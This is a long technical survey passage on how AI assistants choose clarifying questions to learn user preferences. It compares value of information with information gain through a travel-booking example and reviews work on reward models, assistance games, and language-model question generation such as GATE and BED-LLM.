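To calculate a question's expected value of information, the learner updates its belief for each possible answer and finds the highest expected utility any action would have under that belief. It averages these utilities, weighted by the probability of each answer, then subtracts the highest expected utility it could get without asking. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) notes that the subtraction does not change which question ranks highest, but helps the learner decide when to stop asking (see the next section).

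With truthful answers, the candidate questions compare as follows.

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) | Expected utility after asking | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does price matter most?" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.75 | 0 |
| "Does speed matter most?" | 0.375 | 0.81 | 8.50 | 1.75 |
| "Do emissions matter most?" | 0.375 | 0.81 | 7.00 | 0.25 |
| "Which of these two identical trains?" | 0.50 | 0 | 6.75 | 0 |

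The price question yields the most information but is worth nothing, because the assistant books the train whatever the answer. The train is worth 8 after a yes, and after a no it still averages 5.5, compared with 5 for the flight.

The speed question yields less information but is the best one to ask. After a yes, the assistant books the flight, which is worth 9. After a no, it books the train, which now averages 8.33. The overall average is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 8.33 = 8.5, up from 6.75. Every traveller then gets the option she likes best, so no further question could improve this booking. The emissions question yields exactly as much information as the speed question, but only a seventh of the value. After a no, the flight averages 6.33 and the train 6, so the assistant switches to the flight, even though two-thirds of these travellers care most about price and prefer the train.

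Mistaken answers reduce a question's value but don't necessarily change how the questions rank. If the traveller answers correctly 90% of the time, the speed question is worth about 1.2 and the price question is still worth nothing. A learner can also misjudge a question's value if it doesn't put utilities on a common scale, because the calculation averages them across different objectives. If the assistant had recorded a speed-minded traveller's utilities as 1 and 4.5 instead of 2 and 9, her choices would be the same, but the value of the speed question would fall from 1.75 to 0.875. The information gain from these yes-or-no questions would not change.

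Value of information also requires the learner to know which decisions it will face. The answer about price doesn't help the assistant choose between this train and this flight, but it could help if the assistant also had to book a hotel. Information gain therefore suits a learner that will use what it learns for many decisions, or that doesn't yet know what they will be. When there is only one known decision, choosing questions by information gain can waste the person's time.

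### When the best options to recommend are the best to ask about

A shopping site that shows a customer several products is making recommendations, but it can also learn about her tastes from which one she picks. In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) prove that, under certain conditions, the set with the highest expected utility for a customer who will choose one item from it also has the highest value of information as a question. Under those conditions, the site doesn't have to compromise between showing products she is likely to want and products that would reveal her tastes.

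The proof compares using a set of items as a recommendation with using it as a question. If the set is a recommendation, the customer gets the item she picks. If it is a question, the learner sees her pick and can then give her any available item, including the one she picked. Using the set as a question is therefore worth at least as much as using it as a recommendation.

Any question can be turned into a recommendation set by replacing each option with the item the learner would recommend after the customer picked that option. A customer who chooses without error will do at least as well choosing from this set as she would by answering the original question, because the set contains every item the learner might have recommended to her. The best recommendation set is therefore worth at least as much as the best question. Since a recommendation set is worth no less when used as a question,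 the best recommendation set is also a best question.

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate this with four laptops. One has a very fast processor and a poor battery, another has the reverse, and the other two are compromises. Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and the rest are travellers who care only about battery life. Each compromise has an expected utility of 0.55 and each extreme 0.525, so a site that listed the two laptops with the highest expected utility would show both compromises. Customers choosing between those would get an average utility of 0.6, while everyone choosing between the two extremes would get 1.0. A customer's choice from any pair would reveal which kind of customer they are, but only the two extremes are also the best pair to recommend.

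The result applies when the learner asks the person to pick from a set of items and makes its final recommendation after a single answer. The match is exact if people never err. It also holds if they pick each inferior item with the same small probability, as long as the learner may use a smaller set, since each extra item adds another chance of a mistake. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) notes that the result concerns questions about items without attributes.

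Under the logistic model, the match is only approximate. With two options, the best recommendation set's value as a question is at most 0.279 ÷ β below that of the best question. This bound can be too loose to help. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, with utilities between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the best question would raise expected utility by 0.020, while the best pair to recommend would raise it by only 0.005 when used as a question. The shortfall of 0.015 is well within the bound of 0.279, but it is three-quarters of the possible gain. When β was 10, the same pair was both the best recommendation set and the best question.

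The result also saves computation. Scoring questions directly requires finding the best recommendation after every possible answer to every possible set. Searching for the best recommendation set avoids that step and is faster by a factor equal to the number of available items. A quicker method builds the set one item at a time, each time adding the item that improves it most. If people answer without error, the resulting set has at least 75% of the best possible value for pairs and at least 63% for sets of any size.

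### Approximate beliefs for large reward models

To compute any of these scores, the learner must average over its belief about the objective. This is easy with three possible objectives, and manageable when the objective is a weighted sum of a few features, because the learner can sample the weights. But many systems now represent the objective with a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how much a person will like an outcome. Sampling from a probability distribution over all of its parameters, which number in the thousands or more, takes a lot of computation.

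The usual solution has been an ensemble. The learner trains several networks separately, often five, and treats them as samples from its belief. It may then ask about the pair of outcomes on which the networks' predictions vary most. Dropout instead trains one network and switches off random parts of it to produce different predictions. Ensembles multiply the computation needed for training, and researchers have found that dropout can represent the learner's belief poorly.

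Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a belief over far fewer numbers. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a network on a small set of comparisons and records how its parameters move during training. It finds the 200 directions that best describe this movement, then lets the parameters vary only along them. The belief is a bell-shaped distribution over this 200-dimensional space. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates the distribution's centre and spread. The learner then draws 100 reward models from the belief to estimate each candidate question's information gain.

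The saving is large because the learner has to record how uncertainty about each parameter relates to uncertainty about every other. The networks had two layers of 64 units, and the connections between those layers alone have 4,096 parameters. A table relating all of these would have nearly 17 million entries, while a table for 200 directions has 40,000.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, mazes and twirling a pen with a robot hand, with 60 questions per task. It predicted new preferences as well as or better than four established methods. Training was about five times faster than with an ensemble, partly because the filter uses only the latest answer while the ensemble retrains on all of them. It was over 40 times faster than with a method that repeatedly samples the network's last layer. The advantage in accuracy remained when every method used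 only five sampled models. They checked calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, on one task. PreferenceEKF had the lowest error there on one measure and came second to the ensemble on another.

Zhou and Biyik's experiments also support information gain as a score. Of the three scores they tried, it was the only one with which all five methods did at least as well as with random questions.

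Although some methods predicted preferences better than others, the agents that Zhou and Biyik trained with the learned reward models all performed about equally well. The main tests used simulated answers drawn from the same logistic model that the learner assumed. With answers from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among the people, which a distribution with a single peak cannot represent. If some travellers want speed and others want low emissions, a single-peaked belief may centre on a compromise that suits neither group. They also leave open whether the method would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

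### Questions aimed at a treatment effect

Even a learner with an accurate belief cannot tell from it which parts of the objective are worth learning about. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) address this problem for medical decisions with many outcomes in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*. For example, a drug for Parkinson's disease may reduce tremor but worsen cognition, and a clinician has to weigh the two effects. The paper's system shows a clinician two outcome profiles, each with scores for 13 symptoms and complications, and asks which is better.

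Giordani and colleagues want to compare two treatments, levodopa and dopamine agonists. For each kind of patient, they define the treatment effect as the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome of a patient on the agonist to that of a similar patient on levodopa. If this probability is above one half, the agonist is the better choice. They assume that patient data already show how each drug affects symptoms, so the uncertainty comes from the clinician's preferences.

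The score keeps the second form of information gain but replaces the objective with this treatment effect:

targeted information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | treatment effect)

The learner averages the score over the patients it must make decisions about. A question can have a very uncertain answer and still score zero if the answer would not help predict the treatment effect. For instance, if both drugs affect sleep in the same way, how much the clinician cares about sleep hardly matters for this choice. Computing the score exactly would be slow, so Giordani and colleagues approximate the treatment effect as a weighted average of differences in utility. The weights are largest for pairs of outcomes whose ranking is most uncertain under the model, because new evidence about those pairs can change the estimate most.

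They tested the method on 2,000 partly simulated patients, based on a real Parkinson's cohort, with a simulated clinician whose preferences they knew. Every method began with the same 20 random comparisons. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated treatment effect after 80 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000.

| How the learner chose comparisons | Tiny difference between drugs | Mild difference | Strong difference |
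|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| To learn the whole preference model (BALD) | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| To predict individual comparisons between patients | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| To learn the treatment effect | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

When the drugs differed clearly, the results depended heavily on what the learner was trying to find out. After 40 comparisons, trying to learn the whole preference model was no better than asking at random in either the mild or the strong case. The targeted method also led to better treatment choices in the mild case, where its loss from choosing the wrong drug after 80 comparisons was about a quarter of BALD's. Its lead over the method that predicted individual comparisons had nearly disappeared by 150 comparisons, so the benefit is greatest when clinicians have little time. When the drugs had almost the same effects, all three active methods did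 about equally well.

Targeting the treatment effect brings information gain closer to value of information, but the two can still rank questions differently. For the trip, the corresponding target is whether the train or the flight is better for this traveller. The price question provides 0.31 bits of information about that and the emissions question provides 0.12, but only the emissions question improves the booking. Giordani and colleagues did not include value of information in their comparison.

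Giordani and colleagues' simulated clinician also answered from a single set of preferences, whereas real clinicians may disagree with each other and may find profiles with 13 scores hard to compare. The researchers warn that, because the method concentrates its questions on the patients likely to be treated, it may learn less accurate preferences for groups that are rare among those patients.

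## Planning several questions and deciding when to stop

The scores in the previous section are myopic: they treat each question as if it were the last. To plan several questions, a learner can give every belief a value:

V(belief) = the larger of
(a) the best expected utility from acting now, and
(b) the average of V(updated belief) over the possible answers, minus the question's cost, for whichever question makes this highest

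The definition is recursive because V appears on both sides, so the learner works backwards. It starts with the beliefs it could hold at the end of the interview, when it can only act, and uses their values to calculate the values of earlier beliefs. The cost of a question must be in the same units as utility. A cost of 0.5 means the traveller would accept a trip half a point worse to avoid answering.

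After a truthful answer about speed, the assistant knows which booking is better, so further questions about the trip aren't worth asking. It may still not know whether price or emissions matter most, and on average 0.69 bits of uncertainty remain.

Now suppose that the assistant can ask only about price and emissions, at a cost of 0.5 each. On its own, the price question is worth 0 and the emissions question 0.25, so a myopic learner asks neither and books the train. A learner that plans ahead considers what it would do after each answer about price. After a yes, it can stop asking and book the train, which is worth 8. After a no, speed and emissions are equally likely, and the train averages only 5.5. Asking about emissions would then identify the right booking, which is worth 9 in either case, or 8.5 after subtracting the cost of the question. Asking about price first is therefore worth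 the average of 8 and 8.5, minus 0.5 for the price question, which is 7.75.

| Plan | Expected utility of the booking | Expected cost of questions | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book now | 6.75 | 0 | 6.75 |
| Ask about price only | 6.75 | 0.50 | 6.25 |
| Ask about emissions only | 7.00 | 0.50 | 6.50 |
| Ask about emissions, then about price if the answer is no | 8.50 | 0.875 | 7.625 |
| Ask about price, then about emissions if the answer is no | 8.50 | 0.75 | 7.75 |

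The best plan gains 1.75 for an expected cost of 0.75, and it starts with a question that has no value by itself. Starting with the emissions question instead leads to equally good bookings but takes more questions on average, because the first answer settles the choice only a quarter of the time. If each question costs between 0.25 and about 1.17, a myopic assistant asks nothing, even though a two-question plan would gain more than its expected cost. The best plan is still worthwhile if the traveller answers correctly only 90% of the time, since it then gains 1.10 for the same expected cost.

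### The interview as a partially observable decision process

Boutilier formulates the interview as a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's fixed utility function. The learner's actions are its questions and its final decisions. Each question incurs a penalty and produces an answer, with probabilities given by the answer model. A decision ends the process and gives a reward equal to the person's utility for it. The learner does not have to remember the conversation, because its belief already contains everything relevant from it. A solution is a policy that specifies a question or a decision for every belief.

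In the earlier example, where the user loves two neighbouring outcomes in a ring of six, Boutilier's program found such a plan. It first asks about outcome 6. If the user loves it, a question about outcome 5 identifies the pair. If not, the program asks about outcome 4 and then outcome 3, and if the user loves neither, only outcomes 1 and 2 remain. With truthful answers, finding the pair this way takes about 2.7 questions on average. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, the plan is worth about 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the safe option that a myopic learner takes at once.

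Finding the best policy exactly is usually infeasible. Utilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so a belief is a distribution over a continuous space with one dimension for each outcome. Standard POMDP methods rely on a simple shape that the value function has when there are finitely many states, but the value function here lacks that shape. There are also infinitely many possible questions, since a standard gamble can use any probability. Even with only 20 yes-or-no questions available at every step, looking five questions ahead means considering 40<sup>5</sup>, or about 100 million, sequences of questions and answers.

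Boutilier therefore approximated the value of each kind of question with a quadratic formula. His program drew beliefs and questions at random, applied the recursion to them and adjusted the formula to fit. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main stage of this training took 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. After training, the program could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second, from any starting belief. Chajewska and colleagues' program does its calculations during the interview. It could also look several questions ahead, but the person would have to wait.

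The formulas agreed with the recursion to within about 2.5% on average, yet the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Sometimes it kept asking about an outcome when it already had enough information to make the best decision. Boutilier blamed the crude formulas, but another step in his method may have contributed. He represented a complicated belief as a mixture of simple ones and calculated a question's value as the weighted average of its values under the parts. This is exact only if the same continuation is best for every part, though he presents it as exact in general. Otherwise the average is too high, because it is calculated as if the learner could choose the best continuation for each part before knowing which part is true. For the trip, the average would be 8.5 minus the cost, whatever the question. If the assistant could ask only about the traveller's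 favourite colour, the correct value would be 6.75 minus the cost.

### When one question at a time is good enough

Myopic choice takes much less computation than a full plan, and for some scores it is guaranteed to do nearly as well. Golovin and Krause identify a condition for this guarantee in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010). A score is *submodular* if it has diminishing returns, so that adding an item to a small collection helps at least as much as adding it to a larger one that contains the first. For example, each new sensor placed to monitor an area adds less coverage because it overlaps with the ones already there. *Adaptive submodularity* extends this to choices that depend on earlier results, such as which sensors turned out to be faulty. It requires that the expected gain from an item never goes up as more results come in, whatever those results are.

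If a score has this property and no question is expected to lower it, a learner that always picks the question with the highest immediate gain achieves on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best possible plan achieves with the same number of questions. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general. The property also speeds up the search for the next question, because a question's gain can only fall, so the learner can skip recalculating any gain whose old value is below the best current one.

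When answers are reliable, each one rules out some hypotheses. Golovin and Krause prove that the total probability ruled out, which is one measure of progress towards the truth, is adaptive submodular. This measure is the same as volume removal, from the previous section, for a person who never errs. The trip example shows how the other scores differ. The table gives the score of the emissions question at the start and after the traveller has said that price does not matter most, with volume measured as a share of the original belief.

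| Score of the emissions question | Asked first | Asked after a no about price |
|---|---|---|
| Volume removed | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Value of information | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Value of information rises fourteenfold because two answers may be needed together to change the decision. The guarantee does not apply to these increasing returns. Information gain also rises after this particular answer, which is enough to break the condition, but the violation is milder. The emissions question would yield no information after a yes about price, so its information gain, averaged over both answers about price, falls from 0.81 to 0.5 bits.

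A learner could get the guarantee by choosing questions by volume removed, but the guarantee would then cover volume, not the quality of the decision. If the assistant could ask only one question, it would choose the price question, which removes the most volume but does nothing for the booking. Without adaptive submodularity, there may be no good shortcut. Golovin and Krause show that, again under standard assumptions, the best plan for some problems without it can outperform what any efficient algorithm finds by a factor almost as large as the number of items to choose from. These are worst cases, and a small problem like the trip is easy to solve by looking two questions ahead.

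### Rules for stopping

In the full recursion, the learner stops asking when acting now is worth at least as much as asking any question and then continuing optimally. A learner that cannot compute this needs a simpler stopping rule.

The myopic rule is to stop when no single question is worth more than its cost. A learner that follows it may stop too early, as the price and emissions questions show. Chajewska and colleagues' rule is to stop when the expected loss from acting now is small enough. No series of questions could gain more than this loss, because perfect knowledge of the objective would gain exactly that much. If the loss is below the cost of every question, the learner can therefore stop without looking ahead. A larger loss does not guarantee that asking is worthwhile. The assistant's expected loss at the start is 1.75, but if each question cost 1.5, the two-question plan would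 cost 2.25 on average and would not be worth starting.

Chajewska and colleagues' program also chooses each question by its immediate value. If only the price and emissions questions were available and the threshold for expected loss were low enough, it would ask about emissions first and need 1.75 questions on average instead of 1.5. In Boutilier's ring, every first question has an immediate value of zero, so the program's stopping rule would call for another question, but the program would have no basis for choosing one.

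Systems built on language models often use a confidence threshold and stop once one interpretation of the request seems likely enough. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that such thresholds need separate tuning for every task and that other existing methods ignore how much is at stake. Suppose the traveller who answers correctly 90% of the time has said that price matters most. The assistant assigns price a probability of 0.9, and another question about speed would be worth only 0.005. If the train were 40 points worse than the flight for a traveller who cares most about speed, perhaps because she would miss a wedding, the probability would still be 0.9 and the assistant would still book the train. A 90% threshold would end the interview in both cases, even though the same question would be worth 1.49 in the second.

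Dong and colleagues instead have the language model compare the expected gain from a question with the mental effort it demands of the user. They tested this method in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in all four, and scored up to 1.36 utility points higher when questions carried a high penalty.

A hard limit on the number of questions is cruder than weighing each question's benefits against its drawbacks, but it protects the user if the estimates are wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used both in their question-answering tests, so their system could not exceed a fixed number of questions however valuable another one seemed.

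### Planning questions and actions together

So far the learner has asked all its questions first and then made one decision. A household robot acts many times, and it can ask questions before, between or after its actions. Shah, Freire and colleagues compare two designs for this setting in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Rohin Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL. In *reward learning*, one module estimates what the person wants and passes the estimate, which may be a full probability distribution, to another module that acts on it. In *assistance*, a single agent does both jobs and can include questions among the actions it plans.

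In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot's best guess is not very likely to be right. All three pies use the same crust, so an assistive robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants, and finishes the pie. A robot with separate modules cannot form this plan, because its acting module has no way to ask questions and so cannot take later learning into account.

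Planning in this way also affects which questions are worth asking. A module whose only job is to learn the reward function might ask Alice when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if Martians landed, because each answer would give it information about her reward function. An assistive robot would leave out the question about Martians because it does not expect them to land, but would ask it if it learned that they were coming. A learner that scores questions by value of information also avoids irrelevant questions if it knows which decisions are coming, but in reward learning the module that asks the questions does not know this.

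Postponing a question can make it worth asking. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the traveller will need a hotel, that knowing her taste in hotels would add 1 to the value of the booking, and that interrupting her subtracts 0.5. Asking today is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.2. Waiting to ask until she needs the hotel is worth 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15. Waiting works only if she can still be reached then, so a good plan has to account for whether she will be. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applies similar reasoning to robots that adapt while they work. Its method uses expected value to decide both which two actions a person should compare and when to ask.

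An assistive agent can also learn without asking. In another of Shah's examples, a robot is loading the dishwasher when it sees someone collecting the ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could watch a whole baking session and help the next time, but an assistive robot can help during that session.

Actions can replace questions when mistakes are easy to undo, as in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test with users who could correct a wrong answer. Suppose the traveller can change her booking for a penalty of 1. If the assistant books the train straight away, only a traveller who cares most about speed will object, and she ends up with 9 − 1 = 8. Booking first is worth 8.25 on average, while asking about speed first, with a penalty of 0.5, is worth 8.0.

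The two designs are equivalent if all communication must happen before the agent does anything else, as in the original trip example. Shah and his co-authors also considered a compromise people had often suggested, alternating between, say, ten steps of learning and ten steps of acting. Shah argues that this lacks the benefits of assistance because the two modules still plan without regard to each other.

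Shah says that the comparison is about whether people would want the optimal behaviour in each design, and that the paper leaves open how to achieve it. Assistance can be written as a POMDP in which the reward function is a hidden part of the state and the person's behaviour is part of how the environment responds. It therefore has the same computational problem as Boutilier's interviews, with many more actions to consider. In *Assistance with large language models* (2022), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger observed that researchers had demonstrated assistive agents only in toy grid worlds. Instead of solving the planning problem, they trained a language model to imitate people who ask for clarification. The Minecraft assistant described earlier has since shown that planning can work with a vast number of possible goals.

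*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for the case in which the same person and assistant interact many times. The assistant asks no questions and learns only from what the person does. The paper measures performance by *assistance regret*, the gap between the total utility the pair achieves and what the best pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved.

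## Using language models to write questions and weigh answers

So far, the trip assistant has relied on objectives and questions that its designers wrote in advance. A language model can generate both during the conversation. It can write an open-ended question, such as "What would spoil this trip for you?", and identify which bookings fit the reply. It can also predict how a hypothetical traveller would respond, which gives the assistant rough probabilities for the answers before it asks. The assistant can then sample several questions from the model, simulate the answers to each, and ask the question with the best score.

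### Sampling and scoring questions in Battleship

Cognitive scientists have used the game Battleship to study how people choose questions. In experiments by Anselm Rothe and colleagues, people looked at a partly revealed board and asked about the hidden ships. The researchers represented each question as a short program, so a computer could work out its answer for any possible board.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, turned this into a full two-player game. A Captain, who sees only part of the board, can fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question of a Spotter, who sees the whole board. The researchers recorded 126 games played by 42 people, and pairs who asked more questions tended to aim better.

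Their automated Captain keeps a sample of boards that fit what it has seen, and gives more weight to those that match the Spotter's answers. A language model proposes questions and translates each one into Python code. The Captain runs the code on the sampled boards to estimate the probability of a yes, then uses that probability to score the question by expected information gain, allowing for occasional mistakes by the Spotter.

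When language models chose questions without this calculation, the answer was already certain for 18.5% of the questions from Llama-4-Scout, a relatively weak model, and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o. Scoring sampled questions removed nearly all such questions and raised the average information gain per question by up to 0.227 bits.

The Captain picks a question by information gain, then decides whether to ask it by comparing its best chance of a hit now with the best chance it expects to have after the answer. This comparison is a simple form of value of information. With all these additions, Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

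Battleship suits this method because code can give the exact answer for any board. No code can work out whether a traveller who cares about price would mind changing trains, so the learner must rely on the language model's guess. Those guesses can be poor even when a correct answer exists. When Grand and colleagues had 15 models act as the Spotter, combining code with written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points over answering directly.

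### GATE: questions without an explicit score

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used an approach called *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). It instructs a language model to write the most informative question it can, given the conversation so far, with no scoring step. A language model then reads the conversation and predicts what the person would say about new cases. The main experiments used GPT-4 for both tasks.

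They preregistered their experiments, which means that they published their plans for them beforehand, and recruited 388 people for three tasks.

| Task | What the model tried to learn | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Content recommendation | Which online articles the person would like to read | 16 articles |
| Moral reasoning | When the person thinks it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread | 28 situations |
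| Email validation | What the person thinks a valid email address looks like | 54 addresses |

Each person spent up to five minutes with one method and then judged all the test cases for that task. The language model wrote open-ended questions in one version of GATE, yes-or-no questions in another, and examples for the person to judge in the third. For comparison, other participants wrote a description of their preferences, which the researchers used as a prompt. In the article task, two more groups labelled real news articles, chosen either at random or to cover a variety of topics. Each group had 19 to 31 people.

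The researchers scored each method by how much probability the model assigned to each person's actual judgements, with more credit for methods that improved quickly. On this measure, open-ended questions did better than written prompts in the article and email tasks, and better than labelled examples in the article task. In the moral task, they did about as well as written prompts. After the full five minutes, the advantage was not always statistically significant, so some of the benefit came from learning faster.

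On a seven-point scale, participants generally rated GATE as no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt. Yes-or-no questions and examples tended to be less demanding. People who wrote prompts overestimated how much of their preferences they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. One participant in the email task wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

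Without an explicit belief, however, a model may keep generating questions about a topic after it has learned enough. In a further test with an open model, Mixtral, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction and then got more than ten turns of questions about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral generated a question about how running might help in an emergency. Overall, Mixtral's questions were still about as useful as GPT-4's.

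Li and colleagues also repeated the experiments with GPT-4 playing the participants. The methods that did well with these simulated users generally did well with people in the article and email tasks, but not in the moral task. This matters for the methods described below, because researchers tested most of them only on simulated users.

### Adding explicit beliefs

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, combined a language model's questions with an explicit belief about what the user wants, and tested this on online shopping. Their method starts with a fixed list of products. For each candidate question, the language model predicts how a shopper who wanted each product would answer. The method selects the question expected to leave the least uncertainty (entropy) about which product the shopper wants, then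 discards the products that conflict with the reply. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, object that this treats every answer as certain and sorts products only into wanted and unwanted, which doesn't suit vaguer preferences.

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) allowed for degrees of preference and mistaken answers. Their system, OPEN, has GPT-4 list ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and rank them by importance. OPEN maintains a probability distribution over the weight the person gives each feature, starting with more uncertainty about the features GPT-4 ranked highly. Each question compares two options with two features each, so there are 990 possible questions. OPEN selects the question with the highest expected information gain under the logistic model, and GPT-4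 puts it into ordinary language with example articles.

About 40 people used each version of the system for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. The full system improved its predictions the most. Its comparisons were more useful than those GPT-4 chose, and its statistical model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. People did significantly worse when they had to interpret lists of features themselves instead of reading a translation into ordinary language.

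When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions, the kind that had worked best in GATE, did far better than comparisons. OPEN's statistical model weighs evidence reliably, but it cannot use free-form answers or learn about anything missing from its ten features.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, let the model generate complete solutions instead of features. Suppose someone requests a function that searches for an item in a list. The function could return the item's position or only whether the item is there, and if the item appears twice, it could return one position or both. The method samples possible solutions and several questions, works out the answer each solution implies for each question, and asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.

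This rule follows from assuming that all remaining solutions are equally likely and that the user always answers correctly. A question with five equally common answers provides 2.32 bits of information, while a yes-or-no question provides at most 1 bit, but the five-answer question may take the user more effort to answer.

Kobalczyk and colleagues first tested this on 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. Their version had 15 possible animals and a limit of ten questions, which GPT-4o-mini answered. Choosing the question that split the animals most evenly worked better than letting the questioner, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini, pick from its own suggestions. Weighting the animals by the model's probabilities did significantly worse than treating them as equally likely, which suggests that those probabilities were misleading.

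In programming tasks, each question was either whether a proposed test was correct or what output the function should give for a particular input. The method simulated answers by running each candidate program, so it made almost no errors in this step. After four questions, scoring had improved the accuracy of the final code on both benchmarks. As in 20 Questions, the gains were smaller for more capable models.

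### Looking ahead in a conversation

These methods choose one question at a time. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (2024), by Hu, Liu and colleagues, also considers possible follow-up questions. It builds a tree of questions and answers and scores each branch by how much the entropy of the belief has fallen by the end. It then works backwards through the tree, as in the previous section, but aims for lower entropy instead of a better decision. With three candidate questions at each step, two possible answers and two steps, the tree has 36 endpoints.

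*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) retested this approach with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as both questioner and answerer. The tests were 20 Questions with 111 possible targets and a detective game in which the questioner interrogates five suspects to find a murderer. The paper also tested its own method, CA-BED, which looks ahead in the same way but has the model estimate how likely each answer is under each hypothesis.

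| Method | 20 Questions solved | Detective cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, with no scoring | 57.7% | 27.6% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4% | 29.0% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, allowing for mistaken answers | 90.1% | 33.0% |
| CA-BED with yes-or-no questions | 82.9% | 46.0% |
| CA-BED with multiple-choice questions | 89.2% | 38.0% |

On this newer model, Uncertainty of Thoughts was barely better than direct prompting. It discards a hypothesis as soon as one answer contradicts it, so a single ambiguous reply can eliminate the correct hypothesis. Allowing for mistaken answers fixed this in 20 Questions, but games then took an average of 12.8 questions instead of 7.2. CA-BED's graded probabilities helped only in the detective game, where evidence is less clear-cut. All the scoring methods looked two steps ahead, so the comparison does not measure how much the lookahead contributed.

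CA-BED's higher success rates don't show that its questions drew out more information. When a stronger reasoning model read the detective transcripts, it identified the murderer in 94.9% of the direct prompting transcripts but only 43.0% of the CA-BED ones. Arnould and colleagues suggest that direct prompting often includes outright guesses, and a confirmed guess makes the answer obvious to a reader. Even so, the result suggests that direct prompting failed partly because the questioner made poor use of the answers it had.

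### BED-LLM step by step

Choudhury and colleagues designed BED-LLM to work without a fixed list of hypotheses and without assuming that answers are certain. The name combines "Bayesian experimental design" with "large language model". Each turn has five steps:

1. **Propose hypotheses.** The language model lists varied possibilities that fit the conversation so far. The program aims for at least 15 in 20 Questions and five when learning film preferences.
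2. **Discard contradictions.** The model estimates how likely each earlier answer would have been under each hypothesis. The program drops a hypothesis if any of these probabilities is below 0.2, then treats the rest as equally likely.
3. **Propose questions.** The model writes 15 candidate questions, or eight about films. In 20 Questions it sees the surviving hypotheses and tries to divide them evenly.
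4. **Estimate information gain.** The model predicts how likely each answer is under each hypothesis, and the program computes the information gain from these predictions.
5. **Ask and update.** The program asks the best question, drops the hypotheses that conflict with the answer, and requests new ones if too few remain.

The first step is to request a varied list, because language models tend to repeat the same few answers. In one game, the only information available was that the target was famous for contributing to the arts and not to science. When the researchers sampled 200 guesses one at a time, 174 were Vincent van Gogh, Salvador Dalí or Frida Kahlo.

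The fourth step differs from the methods that look for an even split. Suppose the trip assistant has four equally likely hypotheses about what matters most to the traveller, and the model predicts the following chances of a yes.

| | Price | Speed | Emissions | Comfort | Even-split score (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Would you leave before seven to save $40?" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
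| "Do you like window seats?" | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A method that treats answers as certain turns each probability into a yes or no. The window-seat question then appears to divide the hypotheses perfectly, although the answer would reveal almost nothing about what matters most. BED-LLM would select the question about the early start instead.

The filtering in the second step is cruder. If the traveller says yes to the early start, Bayes' rule gives price a probability of 0.56, speed and emissions 0.19 each, and comfort 0.06. BED-LLM drops comfort and assigns one third to each of the others, losing the evidence in favour of price. The model may recover some of this evidence when it generates new hypotheses, because its input includes the traveller's answer.

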